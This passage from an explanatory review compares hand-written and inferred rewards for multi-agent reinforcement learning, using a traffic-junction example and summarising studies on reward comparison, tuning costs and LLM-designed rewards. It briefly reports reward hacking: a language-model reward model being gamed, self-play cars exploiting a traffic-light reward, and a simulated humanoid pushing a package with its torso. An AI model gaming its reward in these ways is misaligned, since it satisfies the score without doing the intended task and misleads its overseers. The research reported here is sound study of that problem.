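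EPIC doesn't penalize harmless differences between rewards, but it still needs a true reward for comparison. Gleave and colleagues suggest using a stand-in learned from a large set of human data, or comparing rewards produced by different methods or data sets and trusting the largest group of rewards that agree. Agreement is weak evidence if the methods share an assumption. In the earlier example, the drivers behind the hedge overestimated the risk, so every algorithm that assumed they knew the true risk would infer the same distorted penalty.

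The result also depends on which moves the comparison includes. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which matched the true reward except near one distant spot, where it was higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on moves from an expert and 0.017 on random moves. A mixture of expert and random moves reached the spot more often and gave a distance of 0.397. New agents trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, about as bad as with adversarial IRL. An engineer who compared rewards only on expert recordings would have approved Mirage.

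Including more moves can bring in impossible ones. EPIC samples a move's start and end states independently, so a car might jump from one side of the junction to the other. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward gives inaccurate values for moves so unlike its training data. Skalse and colleagues also prove that a small EPIC distance doesn't limit the worst-case loss as a share of the range between the best and worst policies, whereas a small distance under their own STARC measures does. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random problems, EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with the actual loss, and a similar STARC measure had a correlation of 0.856.

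These measures are for single agents, and Skalse and colleagues leave groups to future work. Some differences that are harmless for one agent matter in a group. Doubling car A's rewards doesn't affect A's best replies to the other cars, so EPIC would treat the old and new rewards as equivalent. But if the operator trains all the cars on the sum of their rewards, A's delays count twice as much as any other car's.

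Engineers would need the true reward less if they could read the reward a network had learned. Research on this seems scarce, although Gleave and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Michaud, Gleave and Russell on understanding learned reward functions. Gleave and colleagues also suggest that studying one reward closely could give some assurance about others at a small EPIC distance from it. Sapora and colleagues avoid the problem by inferring rewards as program code.

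One can also fit a readable model to an agent's choices. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, asked language models what someone should say about things like a friend's bad cake. They inferred three weights from the answers: one for being informative, one for being kind, and one for appearing to balance the two well. Instructions to be kind or informative shifted the weights in predictable ways, and the fitted weights predicted new answers better than random weights did.

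An engineer could describe drivers or trained cars in the same way, with weights for time, safety and courtesy. But these weights summarise behaviour and do not show how the network produces it. They also cannot show a preference that nobody thought to include in the model.

### Reading every term is not enough

Written rewards have a limit of their own in multi-agent systems: somebody can understand every term correctly and still not know what the agents will do together. Suppose several cars wait at the line and each decides, without seeing the others' choices, whether to go. A car that goes alone earns 2, any cars that go together earn −4 each, and waiting is worth 1.5. There is an equilibrium in which every car goes with the same probability $q$. With $n$ cars, going and waiting must be worth the same:

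$$2(1-q)^{n-1} - 4\left(1-(1-q)^{n-1}\right) = 1.5$$

With two cars, each goes 8.3% of the time, and there is a 16% chance that at least one moves. With four cars, each goes only 2.9% of the time and that chance falls to 11%, so the junction gets slower when more cars need to cross. The reward has no term for congestion, and every car is responding correctly to the others. The same rewards also have equilibria in which one car always goes and the rest wait, so the formula doesn't determine whether the slowdown will happen.

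An operator could work this out for one simple decision, but not for cars that keep moving and changing speed. The only practical test is to train groups of the sizes the junction will have to handle and count how many cars get across.

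## The cost of tuning and of changing a reward

Writing a reward and inferring one both take expert time and computing time, and designers have to repeat some of the work whenever the goals, the other agents or the environment change.

| | Written reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time | Choosing terms and weights, studying failed runs | Arranging recordings, modelling the demonstrators, tuning the algorithm |
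| Demonstrations | None | Recordings of all the agents together |
| Training runs | One for each set of weights tried | At least one inside each fit, and another to test the result |
| After a change | Edit, retrain, recheck | Edit if the reward has readable weights, otherwise often record and fit again, then retrain and recheck |

Rechecking after a change takes about as much work for a handwritten reward as for an inferred one, and it can take a lot. For a limit of 1 collision per 10,000 crossings, the engineer has to repeat about 30,000 collision-free test crossings after every change, however small.

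### Counting the training runs

Suppose the arrival reward stays at 2 and the designer has to choose weights for collisions, hard braking and waiting. Trying three values of each gives 27 combinations. Each needs its own training run, because nobody can tell from the formula what a group of cars will learn. At four hours a run, one machine would take four and a half days to finish all 27.

If one of the cars is an ambulance with its own three weights, there are six weights and $3^6 = 729$ combinations, which would take about four months to run. Running each combination from five random starts, to see how much the results depend on chance, brings the total to 3,645 runs.

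The designer could tune the cars' weights while holding the ambulance's fixed, and then do the reverse. One pass takes only 54 runs. But the weights chosen for the cars may no longer work well once the ambulance's change, so the designer may need several passes, and could still end up with a combination that can be improved only by changing both roles' weights at once.

Arithmetic can rule out some combinations before any training. For example, of the collision penalties 4, 10 and 100, only 100 keeps the risk limit for a five-step wait below 1% at a discount factor of 0.95. If the operator won't accept more than 1%, penalties of 4 and 10 are too low, and adding a waiting penalty would only make the cars take more risk. That leaves 9 runs for one role and 81 for two.

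### Sharing weights and guiding the search

Giving the four identical cars the same three weights, instead of three separate weights each, reduces the number of combinations from 531,441 to 27. Most designers would do this anyway, without thinking of it as a way to reduce that number.

*Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that giving every agent the same weights can limit how well they coordinate. Xia and Herrmann (2026), in *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested a remedy in four simulated tasks where two or three agents had to coordinate while saving energy. They let each agent learn its own balance between the task and energy, but judged the results by the team's fixed balance. The average score across different weightings was 0.10 to 0.29 higher than without this adaptation,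 on scores of about 40 to 51. These gains were no larger than about one standard deviation, so sharing weights seems to have lowered scores only slightly in these tasks, though the agents differed less from one another than a car and an ambulance do.

A guided search uses the results so far to decide which weights to try next. In *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026), each search method tried 128 candidate rewards on each of several simulated traffic-signal networks, training a policy for 40 episodes per candidate. That is 5,120 episodes per method and network, less than a fifth of the 29,160 that a 729-run grid would need at 40 episodes per run.

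*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose promising settings to try next. The two searches took 225 and 43 samples. They tuned settings of the learning algorithm rather than reward weights, but tuning reward weights also requires a training run for each sample. The searches used only two robots, which limits the computation each run needs, but the best settings for two robots may not be the best for ten.

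Shorter runs also reduce the compute needed for tuning. *LLM-ALSO* (2026) searches for shaping weights in two rounds of pilot runs. The first round tests varied candidates, and the second refines the promising ones. Full training then continues from where the chosen pilot stopped. If all 27 combinations at the intersection got a pilot a tenth as long as a normal run, and the best three then got full runs, the total would equal 5.7 normal runs. A short pilot may favour weights that help early in training, so *LLM-ALSO* lets later stages replace its first choice.

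### One policy for many weights

A designer can also train a policy that takes the reward weights as input along with the state. During training, the collision penalty might vary between 2 and 20. An operator who later wants 8 instead of 4 can change the input without retraining, although the cars still need rechecking at the new setting.

The drawback is that one network has to learn many behaviours. According to *Preference-Conditioned Gradient Variations for Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity* (2024), such policies may use fewer resources and be more flexible, but researchers have found they do worse at any given weighting than a policy specialised for it.

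In one comparison, Xia and Herrmann tested methods on tasks with several agents and gave each method 5 million steps of experience per task. MO-MIX, an older method, used all of its steps to train a single network for all weightings. Xia and Herrmann's method divided its steps equally among a fixed set of weightings and trained a separate policy for each. The table shows each method's average score across weightings.

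| Task | Separate policies | One network |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | 40.14 | 36.44 |
| Formation | 46.03 | 39.21 |
| Line | 43.74 | 35.32 |
| Reference | 50.85 | 46.02 |

Xia and Herrmann suggest that sharing one network across all weightings may have hurt MO-MIX. But MO-MIX also uses a different learning algorithm and could choose only discrete actions, while the other methods could choose continuous ones, so the comparison probably overstates how much sharing a network hurts performance. The separate policies also cover only the weightings chosen in advance, and a new weighting would need more training.

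In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained cars by having them practise against copies of themselves. The cars took reward weights as an input, and changing the weights produced the intended range of driving styles. But the cars also exploited the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs. Changing the weights cannot add a missing reward term, so a designer has to add it and retrain the cars.

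The range of weightings a policy learns can also be narrower than the designer intended. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulated hopping robot that falls within a few dozen steps. A common training technique replaces the weightings requested during that attempt with the one trade-off the robot achieved. After many such attempts, the robot has trained on only a small cluster of weightings, whatever range the designer requested.

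### What a round of inference costs

Checking whether a candidate reward explains the recordings requires finding out how agents would behave under it, which normally means training them. The adversarial method doesn't finish this training for every candidate, but one fit still includes a full multi-agent training run, and testing the reward on new agents takes another. MAMQL needed between 4,000 and 13,000 episodes for a fit.

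Inference also has settings to tune, such as how fast the discriminators learn and how often they update. If they learn much faster than the policies, they may recognise the recordings by irrelevant details, and the policies will learn to reproduce those details. If they learn too slowly, $D$ stays near 0.5 and the reward is close to 0 whatever the cars do. Each agent has its own discriminator, and a change in one car's policy changes the data for all the others. Inference may therefore only replace the search over weights with a search over these settings. Trying every combination of three values for three settings takes 27 fits.

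Having to record everyone at once also wastes footage. Suppose each driver's part of a crossing is usable 90% of the time, because drivers get distracted and cameras lose track of cars. All four parts are then usable in only 66% of crossings, so collecting 500 complete recordings takes about 762 attempts. With ten drivers, it takes about 1,430.

### Saving demonstrations through symmetry

*Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tian, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gets more training data from each recording by rotating and reflecting it. If a robot east of its group moves west to join it, then a robot north of the group should move south. Rotation changes positions and directions together but keeps the distances between robots the same. Four rotations, each with and without a reflection, turn every recording into eight.

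They prove that using the symmetry never worsens the upper bound on the error in the inferred reward if the environment and the experts' behaviour are symmetric. They also train the discriminators to distinguish recorded from generated behaviour after the same rotations and reflections.

Tian and colleagues added symmetry to two adversarial methods, including Yu and colleagues' 2019 method, and compared the symmetric versions with the originals on three tasks with ten simulated agents. In Rendezvous the agents gathered, in Pursuit they chased prey that moved 1.5 times as fast as they did, and in Vicsek they aligned their directions. The tests used 100 to 700 demonstrations for Rendezvous and Vicsek and 500 to 2,000 for Pursuit. In Rendezvous, the symmetric versions did better than the originals at every number of demonstrations, and needed fewer demonstrations to match them. In Pursuit, the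 original methods became unstable as the number of demonstrations grew, so more data alone would not have fixed them.

Eight versions of one recording provide less information than eight separate recordings because they all show the same encounter. In Vicsek, the symmetric version of the 2019 method still improved from 266.1 to 286.2 with 300 demonstrations instead of 100. It is also unclear how much data a demonstration contains, since the theory uses the same symbol for the number of recorded steps.

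Tian and colleagues then ran the policies on small wheeled robots. When five robots gathered, they travelled a total distance of 580.8, 13% less than the 668.6 they travelled with the 2019 method alone. When four robots chased a fifth, the distance fell by 17%. These tests did not include policies trained directly on a written reward. In Rendezvous and Pursuit, the experts were programs trained on a written reward, and in Vicsek the demonstrations came from a physics model. The experiments therefore don't show what it would cost to record people.

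At the intersection, the saving would be smaller. If all four arms are alike, an engineer can rotate a recording in 90-degree steps to get four versions. Reflections don't work, because they put every car on the wrong side of the road and turn priority from the right into priority from the left. If one of the roads is a main road, only the 180-degree rotation works, so each recording yields two versions.

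### Two changes at the intersection

Suppose the operator decides to double the weight on collisions. With a written reward, the designer changes −4 to −8 and calculates that the risk limit for a five-step wait falls from 7.5% to 4.5%. Halving the limit would require −10, which the designer can point out before any training. The cars then need at least one new training run. The designer may have chosen the weights for braking and waiting to suit the old penalty, and retesting every combination of three values for each would take nine runs.

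If the inferred reward is a weighted sum with a collision term, an engineer can double that term's weight as easily as in a hand-written reward, without using the old recordings again. A neural network has no single collision weight to double, and the old recordings don't help because they show people acting on the old preference. The engineer could look for drivers who dislike collisions twice as much, but would have to infer their rewards to identify them.

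The second change adds a fifth car, the ambulance. A designer can write its reward without having seen an ambulance at the junction. If the other cars' weights stay fixed, trying three values for each of the ambulance's three weights takes 27 runs. Retuning the weights for both roles takes up to 729. If the other cars should give way to the ambulance, their reward also needs a new term. All five cars have to train together because the original four have never trained with an ambulance, and the number of joint actions at each step rises from 81 to 243.

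If the rewards are inferred, the engineer needs new recordings, because those of four cars contain nothing about what an ambulance driver wants or how other drivers respond to an ambulance. If an ambulance appears in one crossing out of 500, collecting 300 examples means filming 150,000 crossings, unless the engineer stages the examples. The bound on the number of samples also triples, because it grows with the number of joint actions. If the engineer had inferred readable weights for the cars, they might keep those and infer only the ambulance's weights, but they would have to assume that drivers feel the same about colliding with an ambulance as with any other car.

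*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computing time needed to add agents. Its method describes every agent's behaviour as a blend of a few shared patterns and does the slow reward calculation once per pattern. A new agent needs its own recordings and a few blending weights, but not another reward calculation. When the number of agents increased from 8 to 128, the method's computing time grew as the number of agents to the power 0.21, so it did not quite double, while the time for methods that handled each agent separately grew about 16-fold. In a simulated driving task with 128 agents, the method was about 13 times faster than the separate version that calculates rewards in the same way. But each of these agents acts alone, so the method would not account for how an ambulance changes what the other cars do.

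### Rule-based and learned rewards for teams of language models

Research on teams of language models compares written rules with learned rewards more directly, but the learned reward is usually a model trained to judge answers rather than a reward inferred from demonstrations.

In *ReSo*, Zhou, Geng and colleagues (2025) built a team from 63 agents, each a language model with a particular prompt. The system splits a maths or science problem into smaller tasks, lets several agents attempt each one, and scores the answers. It records each agent's average score and uses it to decide which agents get similar tasks later, without changing the language models.

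Zhou and colleagues tried three ways of scoring: a rule that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a general reward model, and a reward model fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. The rule gave the best results, and the general model was vulnerable to reward hacking. The rule didn't require training a reward model, but it did require correct answers, which the team took from existing benchmarks. With any of the three kinds of score, new agents can join the system without retraining all of it.

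The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes how developers avoid collecting human preferences and training a separate reward model by combining rule-based rewards with GRPO, a training algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. The survey also cites a finding that random or incorrect rewards work as well as correct ones for some models. Good results with a rule therefore don't prove that the rule was right.

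Rules take little work only where a program can check the answer. *RLAR* (2026) lets a system choose among scoring tools for a mixture of language tasks. Over more than 8,000 training samples, 96.4% of the calls went to learned reward models and only a few to rules or standard metrics. These tasks involved single models, but a team that writes reports or translates documents would face the same difficulty.

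Some written rewards for teams are very short. In *s³* (2026), the reward is

$$R = S\left(1 - 0.25\,\min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{tokens used by the team}}{N L}\right)\right)$$

where $S$ is 1 if at least one agent finds the correct answer and 0 otherwise, $N$ is the number of agents, and $L$ is each agent's allowance of tokens, the pieces of text a model produces. A successful team that spends half its allowance earns 0.875 whether it has four members or forty. If the penalty were a fixed amount per token, a larger team would pay more for the same behaviour, and the designer would have to tune the weight again each time the team grew.

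Changing a weight in a hand-written reward means editing only one number, but it still requires a new training run. *Controlling Performance and Budget of a Centralized Multi-agent LLM System* (2025) rewards a group of models for good answers and low spending, with a separate training run for each budget. Training with a budget of 0.02 per query led to higher spending than training with 0.001, and the difference carried over to new questions.

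Assigning credit among agents can add work too. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), few methods train every member of a language-model team on the shared reward unchanged. Most either train only the planner or estimate each agent's contribution, in some cases with something like a difference reward. Rules also don't always remove the need for examples. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) adds a few demonstrations early in training because the models seldom ask useful questions on their own.

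### First build and later changes

Nobody seems to have built the same multi-agent system both ways and counted all the costs, so the comparison depends on assumptions. Suppose one fit takes as much computing as two ordinary training runs, and the engineer tries nine settings. Inference then takes 18 runs, plus one to train new agents, for a total of 19. Tuning a handwritten reward with three weights takes 27 runs, so inference is cheaper only if the recordings and the extra expert time cost less than eight runs. A full grid for two roles takes 729 runs, which raises that limit to 710. A guided search with 128 candidates would lower it to 109.

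Writing the first version of a reward by hand will probably take less work than inferring it from demonstrations when the reward has few weights, when arithmetic or a guided search can rule out most of their values, or when no recordings exist. It may well take more work when there are many roles and good recordings are already available, as with public data on road traffic.

The case that writing a reward by hand takes less work is stronger for later changes, at least when somebody can state the change as a term or a weight. Even then, it saves only data and expert time, because both methods require retraining and rechecking the agents. An inferred reward with readable weights offers much the same saving. Writing the reward also has less of an advantage when people can recognise what they want but can't describe it. If passengers find the cars unpleasant but can't explain why, recording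 a few drivers they like may take less work than guessing which term is missing.

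## Combining written and inferred rewards

A designer who can write only part of a reward can combine the two methods. The designer can write some terms and infer the rest, or an algorithm can treat the written reward as evidence about the goal. Language models can also write reward code or help interpret demonstrations. Each combination keeps only some of the advantages claimed for written rewards.

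### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers test a reward in particular environments. If it works there, it is good evidence about the goal in those environments, but not about outcomes that never came up in them. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turn this into a model of the designer. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote and $w^*$ the true ones. The designer is more likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

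$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,w^*\cdot\phi \mid \tilde w\,]\right)$$

Here $\phi$ measures how much of each feature an agent trained on $\tilde w$ produces, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the designer picks good weights. This is the same model of noisily rational choice, applied to writing a reward instead of driving. Bayes' rule then gives each candidate for the true reward a probability. Because the exact calculation is usually too slow, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also approximate it by working out how an agent would behave under the written reward in the training environment, treating this behaviour as $\beta$ demonstrations, and running ordinary IRL on them.

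Suppose the simulator had no cycle lanes but a real junction has one. Cutting across the lane earns a car a reward of 2 at once, while going round takes one more step and earns 1.9. The written reward has no term for cycle lanes, so a car that follows it literally cuts across. Inverse reward design might start with three equally likely weights for entering the lane: −3, 0 and 3. All three would have produced the same driving in the simulator, so they stay equally likely. Their average is 0, so a car that maximised its expected reward would still cut across. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the agent plan for the worst reward in the range. Cutting across is then worth $2-3=-1$, and the car goes round.

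The worst case depends on an arbitrary choice of zero point. If the designer had defined the feature as staying out of the lane, the uncertainty would apply to going round instead. The worst case for going round would then be $1.9-3=-1.1$, and the car would cut across. In preliminary tests, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by setting the value of the agent's average behaviour in training to zero.

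The main experiment in "Inverse Reward Design" used a simulated grid called Lavaland, where a robot has to reach a target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps contained no lava, and the test maps were 5% lava. In one version, the robot could recognise lava, but the written reward gave it no meaningful weight. In the other, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps one classified lava as grass and the other classified it as the target. In both versions, robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally.

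In a harder version, the robot received 50 raw measurements for each cell and no terrain label. The method still worked well when the written reward was a linear function of those measurements. All the robots did worse when the designer had first trained a classifier on dirt, grass and targets, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

The method can't distinguish bad surprises from good ones, so a car might avoid a new lane built for it. It also assumes that designers make random errors, but most of Booth and colleagues' participants made the same error.

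Inverse reward design needs no demonstrators, so it avoids their mistakes, and it guards against some of the designer's omissions. But it weakens the other two advantages of a written reward. If the simulator contained only collision risks of 1% and 20%, the written penalty of 4 would be as ambiguous as the perfect driver's recordings, which fitted any penalty between about 0.26 and 43. At a junction with a 5% risk, the car would wait because the penalty might be 43, although a reader who saw a penalty of 4 would expect it to go. Changing the written penalty from 4 to 8 would have no effect, because the cars would still drive the same way in the simulator.

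### Asking the designer to compare rewards

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) narrows the range by asking the designer questions. In its example, Alice writes a reward for a program that buys flights. She penalises price and layovers but forgets overnight flights, because the best flight in the training data is a cheap, non-stop daytime one. The algorithm then asks her to choose between two rewards that both ignore layovers. One would make the program buy a \$6 overnight flight and the other an \$8 daytime flight. Neither is her best option, but choosing the second shows that she would pay at least \$2 more to avoid flying overnight.

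At the intersection, the algorithm could show the designer a junction with a 5% risk and offer collision penalties of 4 and 20. Cars would go with a penalty of 4 and wait with a penalty of 20. A designer who reliably prefers waiting must want a penalty above about 7, which narrows the range from 0.26–43 to 7–43.

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method with simulated designers on a flight-buying task and a navigation task. After as few as five questions, each offering a small choice of rewards, agents did better in new environments than they did with ordinary inverse reward design. Choosing the most informative questions improved the results further. Asking the designer to set one weight while the others stayed fixed also worked well, and this is easier to understand than comparing two rewards that differ in many ways.

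The method can't learn the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, so it would not resolve the cycle lane question. It also requires knowing how agents would behave under each reward it might offer. Mindermann and colleagues calculated this in advance for a pool of 100 rewards. For four cars that learn together, this could take 100 training runs, compared with 27 for the full grid of three weights.

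### Writing the limits and inferring the rest

Glazer and colleagues gave their robot arm a written reward for its task and inferred only how it should move. A similar division would suit the intersection. The operator may know it will accept at most 1 collision per 10,000 crossings but find it hard to put a number on courtesy. The designer can write the arrival reward, forbid any manoeuvre that would exceed the collision limit, and use recordings of considerate drivers to infer how much they give up to let someone else go first.

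A limit differs from a penalty because no reward can outweigh it. Suppose an algorithm wrongly infers that giving way is worth 1. With a collision penalty of 4, a car would brake suddenly to give way even if braking had a 15% chance of causing a crash. With the limit, the same error could make the car annoyingly slow, but the car could not brake suddenly if it estimated the risk at 15%. The limit still depends on a good estimate of the risk, and that risk changes when the other cars learn new policies.

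The scale of the inferred reward matters because the designer adds that reward to a written one. Recordings alone often can't determine this scale. Suppose the algorithm returns weights of 0.5 for arriving and 0.04 for giving way. The designer's own reward for arriving is 2, so the designer needs to multiply both inferred weights by 4, which makes giving way worth 0.16. Waiting one step reduces the car's reward by 0.1, so the car gives way. If the designer added 0.04 without rescaling it, the car would never give way.

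Even when the reward is scaled correctly, the designer has to decide how often to give it. If a car gets 0.16 every time it yields, it will wait forever in steady traffic, because it gains another 0.06 by yielding to each new car. Giving the reward once per crossing avoids this.

The written parts of such a reward stay readable and easy to change. An operator can tighten the collision limit without new recordings, although the cars need retraining and rechecking. The drivers' mistakes don't affect this limit, but they do distort the inferred courtesy weight. Drivers behind the hedge wait because they believe that a 1% risk is 7.5%. If the algorithm assumes that they know the true risk and have a collision penalty of 4, it calculates that going is worth 1.94 to them and waiting only 1.55, so it has to attribute the difference of 0.39 to courtesy.

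*Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2025) adds an inferred bonus to a written task reward. Neural networks are trained to reconstruct the states that experts visited. They reconstruct unfamiliar states badly, so a small error suggests that a state is typical of the experts. A formula turns small errors into a high bonus and large errors into no bonus. The designer sets how steeply the bonus falls as the error grows, how much weight it gets and how quickly it fades during training.

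They tested this on five simulated bodies learning to move, with one to ten recordings for each. With good experts, the combination beat the written reward alone in three tasks, matched the experts in a fourth, and did not help in the fifth. With flawed experts, the written reward helped the agents outperform the experts in every task.

A bonus that fades can guide early learning, but courtesy would disappear with it. If the bonus stays, it becomes part of the goal. Malomgré and Simoens argue that their bonus leaves the best policies unchanged because it depends only on the state, but this is safe to assume only once the bonus has faded to zero, since potential-based shaping has to reward the change between states rather than being in one. At the intersection, recorded drivers spend a lot of time waiting at the line, so a lasting bonus for typical states could teach a car to stay there.

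### Language models that write the reward

Lee and colleagues' Reward Design Agent automates the trial and error of writing a reward. It starts with an instruction, such as to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target. GPT-5, a language model that can also interpret images, splits the instruction into subtasks and writes several candidate rewards as code, with a term for each subtask. The system trains a policy on each candidate. GPT-5 then scores each subtask from videos of the results and describes what went wrong. The system keeps the best candidate, GPT-5 revises the subtasks and code, and the cycle repeats for five rounds.

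In the package task, a simulated humanoid soon got the package to the target every time, but it leaned on the package with its torso to move it. The model detected the weak hand contact in the videos and changed the code to reward forward movement only while both hands were touching the package. Over the five rounds, the score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68.

Lee and colleagues tested the system on 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm and four humanoid tasks. They compared it with the benchmarks' own rewards and with Eureka, an earlier system in which a language model revises reward code using numerical results but no videos. In the table, alignment measures how well the robot followed the instruction, and success measures how often it reached the goal.

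| | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| Benchmark's dense reward | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The alignment scores came from another language model, GPT-4.1, which may miss the same faults as GPT-5. The comparison with human designers is also somewhat unfair on the humanoid tasks, because Lee and colleagues wrote the instructions for those tasks and the benchmark's reward designers weren't trying to satisfy them. The success rates don't have this problem, and they also favour the automated systems.

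This approach keeps the reward readable because it is code with named terms. It needs no demonstrations, but the language model can make mistakes in writing the reward and in judging the videos. The approach saves expert time but uses more computing. Five rounds take 20 training runs for each tabletop task and 40 for each humanoid task, and using fewer candidates gave worse results. The system also had trouble when subtasks conflicted. In a basketball task, rewards for catching the ball discouraged the robot from learning to throw it.

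### Language that explains a demonstration

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses language models to reduce the ambiguity of demonstrations. For example, a person guides a robot arm holding a mug around a laptop and tells it to "stay away". The recording doesn't show whether the laptop mattered or the person simply liked curved paths, and the instruction doesn't specify what to avoid. One language model compares the recording with the shortest path and expands the instruction to "stay away from the laptop". Another marks each of the 19 numbers that describe the scene as relevant or irrelevant.

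The algorithm then fits a reward network to the demonstrations with ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, plus a penalty for depending on irrelevant information:

$$\sum_j (1-m_j)\,\left|\,r(s^{(j)})-r(s)\,\right|$$

Here $m_j$ is 1 if item $j$ is relevant and 0 otherwise, and $s^{(j)}$ is the state with random noise added to item $j$. For example, when only the laptop matters, the penalty rises if moving the table changes the reward. Hwang and colleagues also tried deleting the irrelevant items, but this worked poorly with the language model's labels because a wrong label permanently removed useful information.

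MIT's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* reports that the method needs nearly five times less demonstration data. This figure comes from simulations in which an earlier form of IRL that also received instructions needed 4.7 times as much data on average to perform comparably, though the paper's abstract gives 4.7 as a maximum. Neither figure compares the method with a written reward. The true preferences in these simulations were weights of 1, −1 or 0 on five features, such as the distance from the laptop, so someone who could say "stay away from the laptop" could have written the weight for that feature directly.

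Hwang and colleagues also trained the method on 1,200 demonstrations by two people with a real robot arm, covering 50 preferences. MIT mentions 50 demonstrations, probably meaning the preferences. On preferences absent from training, the gap between the movements chosen with the inferred reward and the best available ones was 45% smaller than with the earlier method.

Masked IRL mainly recovers one advantage of written rewards, which is that they are easier to change. One network covers many preferences, so a user may be able to request a new preference in words without recording more demonstrations. An engineer can read the relevance labels, but the reward is still a neural network. The method also still models the demonstrator as noisily rational, so it has no specific correction for a shared false belief.

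### Rewards learned without training a policy

*Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes learning a reward from expert data before any agent trains on it. Unlike a reward from adversarial IRL, it would not be tied to one policy, and engineers could inspect, correct and reuse it. Automated agents would search the reward for faults, people would decide which faults matter, and each correction would have to pass tests before release.

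The paper demonstrates much less than this. It appeared in a conference track for new ideas and reports no measurements. It contains an illustration in a simple three-dimensional world, where an audit finds a false area of high reward and a correction removes it. The evidence that such a reward can train an agent comes from the 2025 experiments on the five simulated bodies, but those experiments didn't test whether people could find and repair faults. Malomgré and Simoens (2026) describe an implementation of the wider system in *The Alignment Flywheel*, but acknowledge that they cannot yet provide evidence for all its intended uses.

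A reward that is separate from the policy isn't necessarily readable. A designer can easily adjust the formula that turns the networks' errors into a bonus, but this changes the reward everywhere. To correct the reward at one junction, someone has to add a local patch or retrain the networks. Malomgré and Simoens acknowledge that simpler models, which compare a state with stored examples, are easier to edit but often generalise poorly, while deep networks generalise better but may lose other knowledge when edited.

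The reward also reproduces the demonstrators' mistakes, because it favours states that look like theirs. The drivers' unnecessary waiting behind the hedge would count as expert behaviour unless someone corrected it. Under the proposal, a form of potential-based shaping would keep such a reward from changing the agent's main task. But the reward could then only guide learning, and couldn't add a preference, such as courtesy, that the written reward lacks. Of the three advantages, making changes with less effort seems the most likely to remain, but nobody has yet measured how much effort it saves.

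### Tests with several agents

Hadfield-Menell, Mindermann, Lee, Hwang and their colleagues all tested their methods with one agent at a time, as Malomgré and Simoens did in 2025. Hwang and colleagues leave multi-agent settings to future work. Malomgré and Simoens suggest that groups of agents could use their method to learn and revise social norms, but they don't test this.

Two related approaches have been tested with groups of agents. Yin and colleagues used expert routes to adjust a written reward for up to 20 vehicles, and Urgun and Gungor used a language model to help design rewards for agents sharing a kitchen.

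Results with one agent may not carry over to several. Inverse reward design assumes that a written reward works in training because it reflects the designer's goal. With four cars, it may work partly because they happened to learn the same convention about who goes first. Worst-case planning could also halt the whole junction, since an unfamiliar road marking might make every car wait. The Reward Design Agent could use a video of two cars stuck at the line to detect a problem, but not to identify which car's reward needs changing.
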